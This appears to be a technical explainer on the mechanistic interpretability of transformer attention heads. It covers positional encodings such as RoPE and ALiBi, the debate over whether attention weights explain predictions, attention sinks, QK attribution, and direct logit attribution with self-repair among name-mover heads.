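Large weights can also connect features that never appear together. Suppose an attention head matches "chess opening" at the destination with "chess player" at the source. Because of superposition, the direction for "knitting stitch" might have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for "chess player". The head's weights then connect chess openings to knitting stitches 60% as strongly as to chess players. If no training text mentions both chess openings and knitting stitches, this connection doesn't affect the training loss, so there is no pressure to remove it. It can't be identified as accidental from the weights alone.

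One remedy is to combine the weights with a run of the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that does this. If we split the stream at the destination into the outputs o_m of earlier components, the score becomes

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_k σ_k (u_k · o_m)(v_k · x_j)

with one term for each combination of a component and a direction. ACC++ estimates how much each combination raises the attention weight, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the source in the same way and repeats the process for the earlier heads it finds. On the John and Mary task in Gemma-2 2B, this gave an average of 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the group's 2025 method.

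A language model then described each connection and judged whether the description was a better fit for the texts where the connection was strongest than for random texts. By this test, the descriptions were meaningful for 63% of the connections in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

The traces also show that mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small uses different information depending on the order of the names. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The head's weights are the same in both cases, so finding out which cue it uses requires running the model.

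## How do positional encodings change the analysis of attention?

An attention score x_i^T W_QK x_j depends on the contents of two residual stream vectors, not on the distance between them. If the stream held only token embeddings, a first-layer head would produce the same output at the final period of "dog bites man." as at the final period of "man bites dog."

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that the causal mask provides a little positional information. A head that attends equally to everything up to position i gives the first token a weight of 1/i, which later layers can use to determine the token's position. But Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that a single head without positional encodings can't always attend to the previous token. If a text is a start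 token followed by the same word twice, both copies of the word get the same score, so each gets less than half of the attention.

Models with no positional scheme still work, because several layers together can recover positions from the mask, but they work less well. When Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Wikipedia, perplexity was 4.86 without a scheme and 4.46 with the usual one.

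### Where the position goes

The main schemes differ in where they add the information:

| Scheme | Where position enters | Score before softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned or sinusoidal embeddings | The residual stream, before the first layer | (e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) in the first layer |
| Toy models of Elhage and colleagues | Queries and keys | (x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j) |
| ALiBi | The scores | x_i^T W_QK x_j − m(i − j) |
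| Rotary encoding | Queries and keys | x_i^T W_Q^T R(j − i) W_K x_j |

Here e is a token embedding, p is a vector for the position, and R is a rotation. GPT-2 uses learned embeddings, while the original transformer used sinusoidal ones, made of sines and cosines of the position. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is near-universal in open language models, according to Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*

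ALiBi is the easiest to analyze. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, with a slope m for each head, so the QK table remains exact and one only has to subtract a known number from each entry.

### Position in the stream

Additive embeddings give the four token and position terms already familiar from GPT-2:

s_ij = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

The fourth term doesn't depend on the text. In a previous-token head, it must be large when j = i − 1 and small otherwise.

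Sinusoidal embeddings make that easy. Suppose two coordinates of the stream hold p_i = (cos θi, sin θi). Moving one position along the text rotates this vector by the angle θ. If W_QK acts on these two coordinates as a rotation by θ, multiplied by a constant c, the fourth term becomes

p_i^T W_QK p_j = c cos(θ(j + 1 − i))

which is largest at j = i − 1. One frequency isn't enough for a long text, because the cosine repeats. At θ = 1, the token seven positions back scores 0.96c, almost as much as the previous token. Adding up several frequencies fixes this, since they rarely all peak together anywhere else. By rotating these coordinates further, W_QK can select any other distance. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tended to have a few mainly positional heads, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

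Positional information in the residual stream also reaches the values and the logits. A head that attends to position j moves W_OV p_j along with the information about the token. The direct path gains a term W_U p_i, which favors the same tokens at position i regardless of the text.

### Pointer arithmetic

Because a position vector works like an address, heads can move it around and calculate with it. This is what lets a model like GPT-2 build an induction head without a previous-token head. On the text A B C D A, it works like this:

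1. At position 5, a first-layer head attends to the earlier A at position 1. A positional term in its score keeps it from attending to itself. Its OV circuit copies p_1 into a separate subspace of the stream at position 5.
2. A second-layer head reads p_1 into its query. Its W_QK rotates the vector one step forward, so the score is c cos(θ(j − 2)), which peaks at position 2.
3. That head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2, so the model predicts B.

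The second head's score contains the term

Σ_m A^g_im p_m^T (W_OV^g)^T W_QK^h p_j

where g is the earlier head and h is the later one. This is Q-composition, and the key at B only has to contain B's own position. On repeated text, the attention pattern is the same as in the standard mechanism, so telling the two apart takes a look at the weights or an ablation. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues and models with rotary encoding don't add position to the stream, which rules out this use of position embeddings.

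### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different speed, ranging in the original version from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

Let R(n) be the matrix that rotates every pair by n steps. Undoing i steps and then making j steps amounts to j − i steps, so R(i)^T R(j) = R(j − i). The score is therefore

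s_ij = (R(i) W_Q x_i)^T (R(j) W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R(j − i) W_K x_j

The attention score now depends on the positions i and j only through their distance, j − i. A family of matrices W_Q^T R(j − i) W_K, one for each distance, replaces the single matrix W_QK. The new matrix equals the ordinary W_QK only at distance 0.

To see what a single pair contributes, let r = i − j be the distance. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write the contribution as

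(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) cos(θr) + (q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1) sin(θr)

The two brackets depend on content, and the cosine and sine depend on distance. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, so 128 fixed matrices, two for each pair, describe its scores at every distance when weighted by the cosines and sines.

Take one pair that turns by 0.5 radians per step, with the query q = (1, 0). The table gives the scores for two possible keys:

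| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| k = (0.88, 0.48) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The second key is the first one rotated by 0.5 radians. If every token had this query and this key, the head would attend most to the previous token in any text.

The preference is weak, but longer vectors strengthen it. If both vectors were three times as long, the previous token would get 60% of the attention over these four positions. At that length, with a pair that turns by 1 radian per step and a key rotated to match, it would get 97%. Pairs that turn faster are therefore better for positional heads.

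The second row also shows that rotary encoding does not always make attention fade with distance, although such fading is a common explanation of why the encoding works. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. Attention fades with distance when the query and key already point the same way, as in the first row.

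### What the frequencies are used for

Barbero and colleagues then looked at Gemma 7B, an open model from Google whose heads have 128 pairs each. They measured the average length of each pair's part of the queries and keys, which limits how much that pair can add to a score. The slowest pairs had by far the longest vectors in every layer. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using fast pairs, one to attend to the current token and the other to attend to the previous token.

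Both heads seem to work much like the second example above. For one token, the current-token head's score was 383 for the token itself and 82 for the previous token, where perfectly aligned vectors would score 484. The previous-token head fits the construction less closely, since its scores were mostly less than half the maximum.

Another head uses both fast and slow frequencies. It attends to an apostrophe if that was the previous token, and otherwise to the start of the text. Fast pairs pick out the previous position. One slow pair, turning by about 0.0002 radians per token, adds roughly +25 to the start token's score and −85 to any other token's. At Gemma's maximum distance of about 8,000 tokens, the formula for a single pair gives +21 and −106, so the pair still strongly favors the start token. At around 11,000 tokens, its contribution to the start token's score would turn negative. Barbero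 and colleagues prove that, in a long enough text, a head with a single frequency can't reliably attend to a given token at every position where it might appear.

They concluded that fast pairs serve position and slow pairs serve meaning, and that slow pairs would do their job better without rotating. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models with some of the rotations removed:

| Encoding | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, FlanV2 (instructions) |
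| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs rotate | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Slowest quarter doesn't rotate | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter doesn't rotate | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

The differences are tiny, and on Wikipedia even stopping the fastest-rotating pairs helped slightly. The safest conclusion is that a model doesn't need its slowest rotations at this text length.

Later studies mostly agree that the speeds have different uses. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, swapped parts of a text and checked whether a head's attention stayed at the same positions or followed the tokens. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, heads whose attention followed the tokens used slow pairs, and heads whose attention stayed in place used moderately fast ones. The very fastest pairs were associated with nearly uniform attention, which doesn't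 fit a simple division into slow pairs for tokens and fast pairs for positions. In small models trained on artificial tasks, a head could do a positional task only if it had access to fairly fast pairs.

Bayram tested larger models by ablation, extending a 2025 result by Chiang and Yogatama. The models had to recall a random passphrase hidden in a long text. When Bayram set the slowest 32 of 128 query and key dimensions to zero in the heads that retrieve the passphrase, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left recall at 0.98. The effect had the same direction in all five models.

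Wu and colleagues dispute the interpretation because a slow pair still responds to distance, only gradually. In their theory, a pair with speed θ can put distances in order only up to half a turn, or π/θ tokens. If the distances that matter reach up to W tokens, training should therefore favor a speed of π/W, the fastest that covers them all. They trained two-layer attention-only models on artificial sequences divided into blocks whose tokens share a hidden value. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average speed the models used fell in inverse proportion to block length, with a constant of 3.02, close to the predicted π. Models trained on longer math problems also used slower pairs than models trained on shorter ones.

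This is good evidence that the distances in the training data help determine which speeds a model uses. It doesn't show that slow pairs in a large language model carry no information about meaning, because each pair's contribution combines content with distance. Bayram's result fits both views, since recalling a passphrase requires matching content over a long distance. Heads that match content only over short distances would be a better test. The usual speeds don't seem ideal. *LeRoPE* (2026) lets training adjust them, which lowered the loss at every model size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, ordinary rotary encoding needed 3.4% more compute to reach the same loss.

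### Which weight analyses survive

Rotary encoding changes only the attention pattern. The OV circuit is still W_O W_V at every distance, so expanded OV tables, the copying test and V-composition scores need no correction. Freezing the attention patterns works as before, since the recorded patterns already include the effect of position.

The QK circuit is harder to analyze. The table W_E^T W_QK W_E is exact only when a token attends to itself. For a pair of dimensions that rotates by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the table is still almost right 100 tokens away. For a pair that rotates by 1 radian per token, the cosine part has the opposite sign three tokens away. The table therefore describes heads that match content through slowly rotating pairs fairly well, but it describes positional heads poorly. The K- and Q-composition scores have the same problem because they contain W_QK.

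Singular vectors can change with distance too. Suppose a head has W_Q equal to the identity and a W_K that doubles coordinate 1, so that W_QK is

| | Source coordinate 1 | Source coordinate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination coordinate 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Destination coordinate 2 | 0 | 1 |

The strongest term of W_QK matches (1, 0) at the destination with (1, 0) at the source. With a rotation of 0.5 radians per step, the source direction at distance 3 is still (1, 0), but the matching destination direction is (0.07, −1.00), almost at right angles to the original. Someone analyzing W_QK alone would look for the wrong feature at the destination.

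On a particular text, one can avoid the problem by using the matrix for the actual distance between the two tokens. The score is then bilinear in the two stream vectors again and splits exactly into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for a single W_QK but point out that it can be extended to rotary encoding.

### Rotating the values too

García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, extend the rotation to the values. Each value is rotated according to its source position, and the weighted sum is rotated back according to the destination. For one head, the result is

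h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O R(j − i) W_V x_j

The OV circuit is now also a family of matrices, one for each distance. Suppose a head's value for some token is (1, 0), this pair rotates by 0.5 radians per step, and W_O uses the first coordinate to promote a copy of the token. With equal attention weights, the head promotes the copy by 1, 0.88, 0.54 and 0.07 at distances 0 to 3. The copying test would have to be applied separately at each distance.

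In the path expansion, each head's term A ⊗ W_U W_OV W_E splits into a sum over distances. Each part contains only the attention weights at one distance and has its own OV table. The model is still linear when the attention patterns are frozen, because the rotations are fixed matrices. However, where a head attends and what it moves are no longer independent.

The change seems to help models. In a GPT-2-style model of 354 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training length of 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, with a standard method of slowing the rotations for longer texts, perplexity fell from 48.61 to 18.40. García-Castellanos and colleagues have not established why the gain is much larger on long texts. They also point out that DeepSeek-V4 performs the same operation, because its compressed attention uses one vector as both key and value. A distance-dependent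 OV circuit therefore already exists in a large model.

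## Do attention patterns explain what a model does?

Attention patterns are the easiest part of a transformer to look at. Coloring the words of a text by their attention weights produces a picture that seems to show which words the model used. Researchers treated such pictures as explanations before the transformer existed, and in three 2019 papers, researchers debated whether this was justified.

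### The dispute of 2019

The models in this dispute were mostly recurrent classifiers, not transformers. Their recurrent networks read a text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a movie review was positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. One such measure was the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. They ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They also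 tried a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Task | τ, recurrent model | τ, words processed separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 |

In the recurrent models, attention agreed similarly weakly with how much the output changed when each word was deleted in turn. Deletion and gradients mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention, so noise from unimportant words probably doesn't fully explain the weak agreement.

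Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to give a different prediction. They tested this by shuffling the weights at random and by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were easy to find for most tasks, but not for hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

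Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three words contribute the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2. A movie review in this dataset has 179 words on average, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so a great many sets of weights give the same answer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set themselves a lower bar. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors that go into the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled the rest up so that they again added up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In one experiment, the classifier sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, with attention over sentences:

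| Which erasure changes the decision? | Share of texts |
| --- | --- |
| Only erasing the sentence with the highest weight | 8.7% |
| Only erasing a random other sentence | 1.3% |
| Either one | 0.5% |
| Neither | 89.6% |

The highest attention weight picks out a more important sentence than chance would, but removing that sentence usually doesn't change the decision. Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time, in order of either gradient or attention weight, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

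### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because a trained part of the model computes them. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that part and chosen new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce these alternative weights.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. With the same weight on every word, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does just as well without its learned attention weights, finding other weights that work is not evidence against attention as an explanation.

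Next, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as far from the original ones as possible. This often worked. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights were very different. To see whether the new weights were as good as the old ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both to a simple network that sees each word on its own:

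| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Short movie reviews (SST) | Movie reviews (IMDB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights improve the predictions of a separate network that did not produce them, so they must carry some information about which words matter. On both sets of movie reviews, that network does worse with the alternative weights than with no weights at all. Yet the model that produced the alternative weights classifies IMDB reviews as well as the original model does. It presumably moves the evidence into the vectors of other words and then attends to those.

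Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can offer a plausible account, but anyone looking for the one true account should be cautious, given their results. That seems right, and it means much of Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to recurrent models. The alternative attention weights show that different weights can produce the same prediction, but not that the weights the model used had no effect.

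### What composition adds

All three papers point to the mixing of information between words before the attention layer as the source of the problem. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because it can put information from every other word into each word's vector. A transformer has the same problem from its second layer on.

Elhage and colleagues describe their framework as a list of ways attention patterns can be misleading, at least in attention-only models. When a head acts alone, reading token embeddings and writing to the logits, its pattern is easy to interpret because each attention weight just scales the attended token's effect on the logits. This interpretation fails under Q-, K- or V-composition, because a position may then hold information that an earlier head moved there.

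An induction head's attention pattern shows which earlier token the head is about to copy, but it doesn't show that the head found that token only because a previous-token head had marked it. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that it always attends one token back, so a reader might dismiss that head as trivial. In larger models, the attended word itself can be irrelevant, as when a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" to an "a" that carried features for Zambia.

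### Weighting by what the head moves

Even a single head's output depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. Position j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole product, ‖A_ij W_OV x_j‖ (their version also includes the constant that some models add to each value). For example, a position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4, over four times as much as a position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, which contributes 0.09.

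They tested this on BERT, which puts a separator token at the end of each passage. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to this token, and one suggested that heads do so when the pattern they respond to is absent. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors were small, and smallest where the attention weights were largest. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was.

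People had marked which German word corresponds to which English word, so word matches taken from a translation model could be checked against theirs. Picking the source word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Picking the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%, better than one standard word-alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%).

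Elhage and colleagues displayed attention heads in a similar way, but multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector v_j. The version with W_OV is safer because a head's value coordinates are arbitrary, and rescaling them changes the lengths of the value vectors without changing the model's output.

A vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Two vectors with equal lengths and weights cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector has no effect if no later component reads its direction.

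### Why so much attention goes to the first token

In language models, an attention head that has no match in the text usually attends to the start of the text, which is called an attention sink. The standard explanation, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits to Xiao and colleagues (2023), is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing matches.

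An attention sink can keep a head nearly inactive when no token matches. Suppose a head attends over 100 tokens, where the sink has a score of 6 and the other 99 have a score of 0. The sink gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99), or 80% of the attention, so the head adds little to the stream if the sink's value vector is close to zero. When a real match appears with a score of 10, it gets 98% of the attention and the sink's share drops to 2%.

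A sink can therefore matter a great deal while contributing almost nothing. In the example, if we delete the sink before a match appears and rescale the other weights, each of them becomes five times larger, and the head adds five times as much unwanted material to the stream. An erasure test like Serrano and Smith's would rank the sink as very important, even though the length of its weighted vector would be almost zero. Both measurements would be correct. *Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that removing sinks can severely damage ordinary language models.

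How a model builds a sink is less settled. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low at first and then jumps at around layer 2, the same layer where the length of that token's residual stream vector jumps. This suggests that the long vector triggers the sink, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Models probably don't all build sinks the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the components responsible in GPT-2 and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of them.

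Models may share a need for sinks even if they build them in different ways. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model has to react to a trigger. This fits the off-switch explanation, since a head that reacts to a trigger has nothing to do most of the time. Some sinks behave differently from the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds, across 11 families of models, weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers and sometimes last for only part of the network. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that sinks in these models move while the model fills in the text and that masking them does little harm.

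### Why did the head look there?

Value-weighting improves the account of what a head moved, but like any analysis with frozen attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. For many prompts, that is the interesting part. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "B". An analysis with frozen patterns can trace the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but it can't explain why the heads attended to "B" rather than "A" or "C".

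Their remedy, QK attribution, uses the fact that a score is bilinear before softmax. First, a sparse autoencoder breaks each residual stream vector into features. If the destination vector is x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m and the source vector is x_j = Σ_n b_n g_n, where a_m and b_n are the strengths of the features and f_m and g_n are their directions, the score is

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_m^T W_QK g_n)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so one can sort the pairs by the size of their terms. In practice, the sum also includes terms for a constant and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and with these it equals the score exactly.

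In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. In both cases, the answer depended on mostly generic features at "banana". These features didn't differ between the two cases in a way that explained the answers, but different heads moved them.

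One group of heads, the "concordance heads", attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together. A second group, the "discordance heads", does so when they don't. QK attribution shows why:

| Feature pair | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yellow and banana | raises | lowers |
| red and banana | lowers | raises |

The OV circuits of the concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while those of the discordance heads write a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No".

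To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the input to these heads' queries, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. The concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to the second number in "18+5=23?" than in "18+6=23?". How much else these heads can check is still unclear.

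### The limits of explaining scores

QK attribution explains an attention score, which softmax then converts into an attention weight by comparing it with the scores at other positions. A high score at another position can therefore reduce the attention on "banana" while the score for "banana" and its explanation stay the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for the competing positions too, but someone still has to look through them by hand to find the ones that matter.

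Gradients through softmax have a different weakness, which Elhage and colleagues point out for induction heads. The derivative of a weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.0099 for a weight of 0.99. If we lowered the score by 6, the gradient estimate would be a fall of about 0.06, but the weight would actually fall from 0.99 to about 0.20. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a gradient method would therefore show almost no dependence on the key. It would miss the token before the attended one, even though that token made the match possible. QK attribution avoids this because it stops before softmax.

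The method also explains only one step of the model's computation. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, it showed that the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature at "1945". Kamath and colleagues could trace that feature back only partway, because their autoencoders had missed parts of the residual stream.

### One behavior, many heads

The single head may be the wrong unit to study, though we have treated it as the natural one so far. Kamath and colleagues could stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing the second "Aunt" with "Sally" by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys, but they had to do so in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads make up for the ones that stop attending. If so, finding no change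 after switching off one head is weak evidence that the head had no role.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for features spread over heads more directly. They found that their replacement for an attention layer worked better when each feature could use several heads. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. This suggests that heads in different layers carry some of the same features, but a more compact description doesn't prove that the model itself uses those features. In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behavior that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

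Luger and colleagues did find the opposite case, a single head with several unrelated functions. Their tool for exploring heads, HeadVis, shows a head's attention on many texts, summarizes its queries, keys and outputs, and runs QK attribution on any pair of tokens. An earlier study had described one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. With HeadVis, they found that the head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". When they tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed.

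This is a reason not to name a head after the task in which someone first noticed it. Checking is easier now that the website Neuronpedia offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). But HeadVis examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it can miss rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as the one followed by the head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe if there is one and otherwise to the start of the text.

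### What one can conclude from a pattern

The safest conclusion to draw from an attention pattern is that a head moved almost nothing directly from a position whose weight is near zero on a given text. The head's contribution from position j to position i is A_ij W_OV x_j, which is tiny when A_ij is near zero unless W_OV x_j is very large. The same information may still have reached position i through another head, or through a position that had already picked it up.

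A large weight supports less than it seems to. It shows that the head read from a position, and each further claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The head moved much information from there | The length of the weighted vector |
| The information was about the word at that position | A first-layer head, or a check of what earlier layers had written there |
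| The head looked there because of a certain feature | QK attribution, including the competing positions, and a test that changes the feature |
| The head does this in general | Many varied texts |
| The prediction depended on it | The head's effect on the logits, or an ablation that allows for other heads taking over |

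## How much does each component contribute to a prediction?

A head can attend strongly to a word without affecting the prediction. To measure the head's effect, we have to follow its output to the logits. The first step is easy because the residual stream is a sum.

### Splitting a logit into parts

At the position where the model makes its prediction, the final stream vector is x = Σ_c o_c, where o_c is the output of component c. The components are the embedding, every attention head and every MLP layer. The final normalization divides x by a scale S, and the unembedding takes the dot product with one row of W_U for each token. If w_a is the row for token a, its logit is

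logit_a = w_a · x / S = Σ_c (w_a · o_c) / S

apart from constant bias terms. (The other steps of layer normalization are linear, so we can fold them into W_U.) Each term in the sum is the direct logit attribution, or DLA, of one component. S depends on the whole stream, so we have to take its value from the actual run and hold it fixed.

DLA uses only a component's output, so it works for MLP layers even though they are nonlinear. A single run of the model gives the attribution of every component. The same unembedding can also decode the whole residual stream partway through the model, but DLA applies it to one component at a time.

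A single logit is hard to interpret, because adding 5 to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average logit, or split the difference between two logits:

logit_a − logit_b = Σ_c (w_a − w_b) · o_c / S

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a small model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", and its logit difference splits into four parts. We then ablate head A and split the difference again:

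| Component | Normal run | Head A ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct path | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| MLP layer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The direct effect of a component is how much the output changes when we remove the component but hold all the others at their normal outputs. For head A it is 2.0, the same as its DLA. The total effect is how much the output changes when we remove the component and let later components respond. With head A removed, head B subtracts only 0.1, which is 0.7 less than before, so the total effect is 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. The gap of 0.7 between the two effects is called self-repair. Without it, removing head A would have left the model with no preference between the names.

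In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) take these definitions from causal inference. They point out that only components at the final position can directly affect the prediction, because anything written at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known example of self-repair comes from the sentences about Mary and John, which have to end with the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) called this task indirect object identification and described a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to do it. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

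To find the heads at the end of the circuit, they used path patching. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, recorded a head's output, and inserted it into the original run only along paths that reach the logits without going through another head. Unlike DLA, this method includes paths through later MLP layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive effects. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative effects, so they pushed the prediction away from the right answer.

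Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the normal run, while others had done something different, such as copying both names equally.

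In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups' extra contribution did support the answer.

Backup heads are hard to identify from their individual effects in the intact model. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two heads is active. While the first is active, removing the second changes nothing, so the second looks like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues scored methods for picking out the backups on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best standard attribution method they applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Their own method, which measures how much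 a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, scored 0.941. Looking for heads that are active together scored 0.93, but removing the heads it picked matched the effect of removing the known backups much less closely.

### Copy suppression

The negative heads also contribute to self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that, on ordinary web text, head 10.7 attends to earlier tokens that the preceding layers predict will appear again, and lowers their logits. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

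The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the head with a stripped-down version that could only suppress copies, the replacement preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

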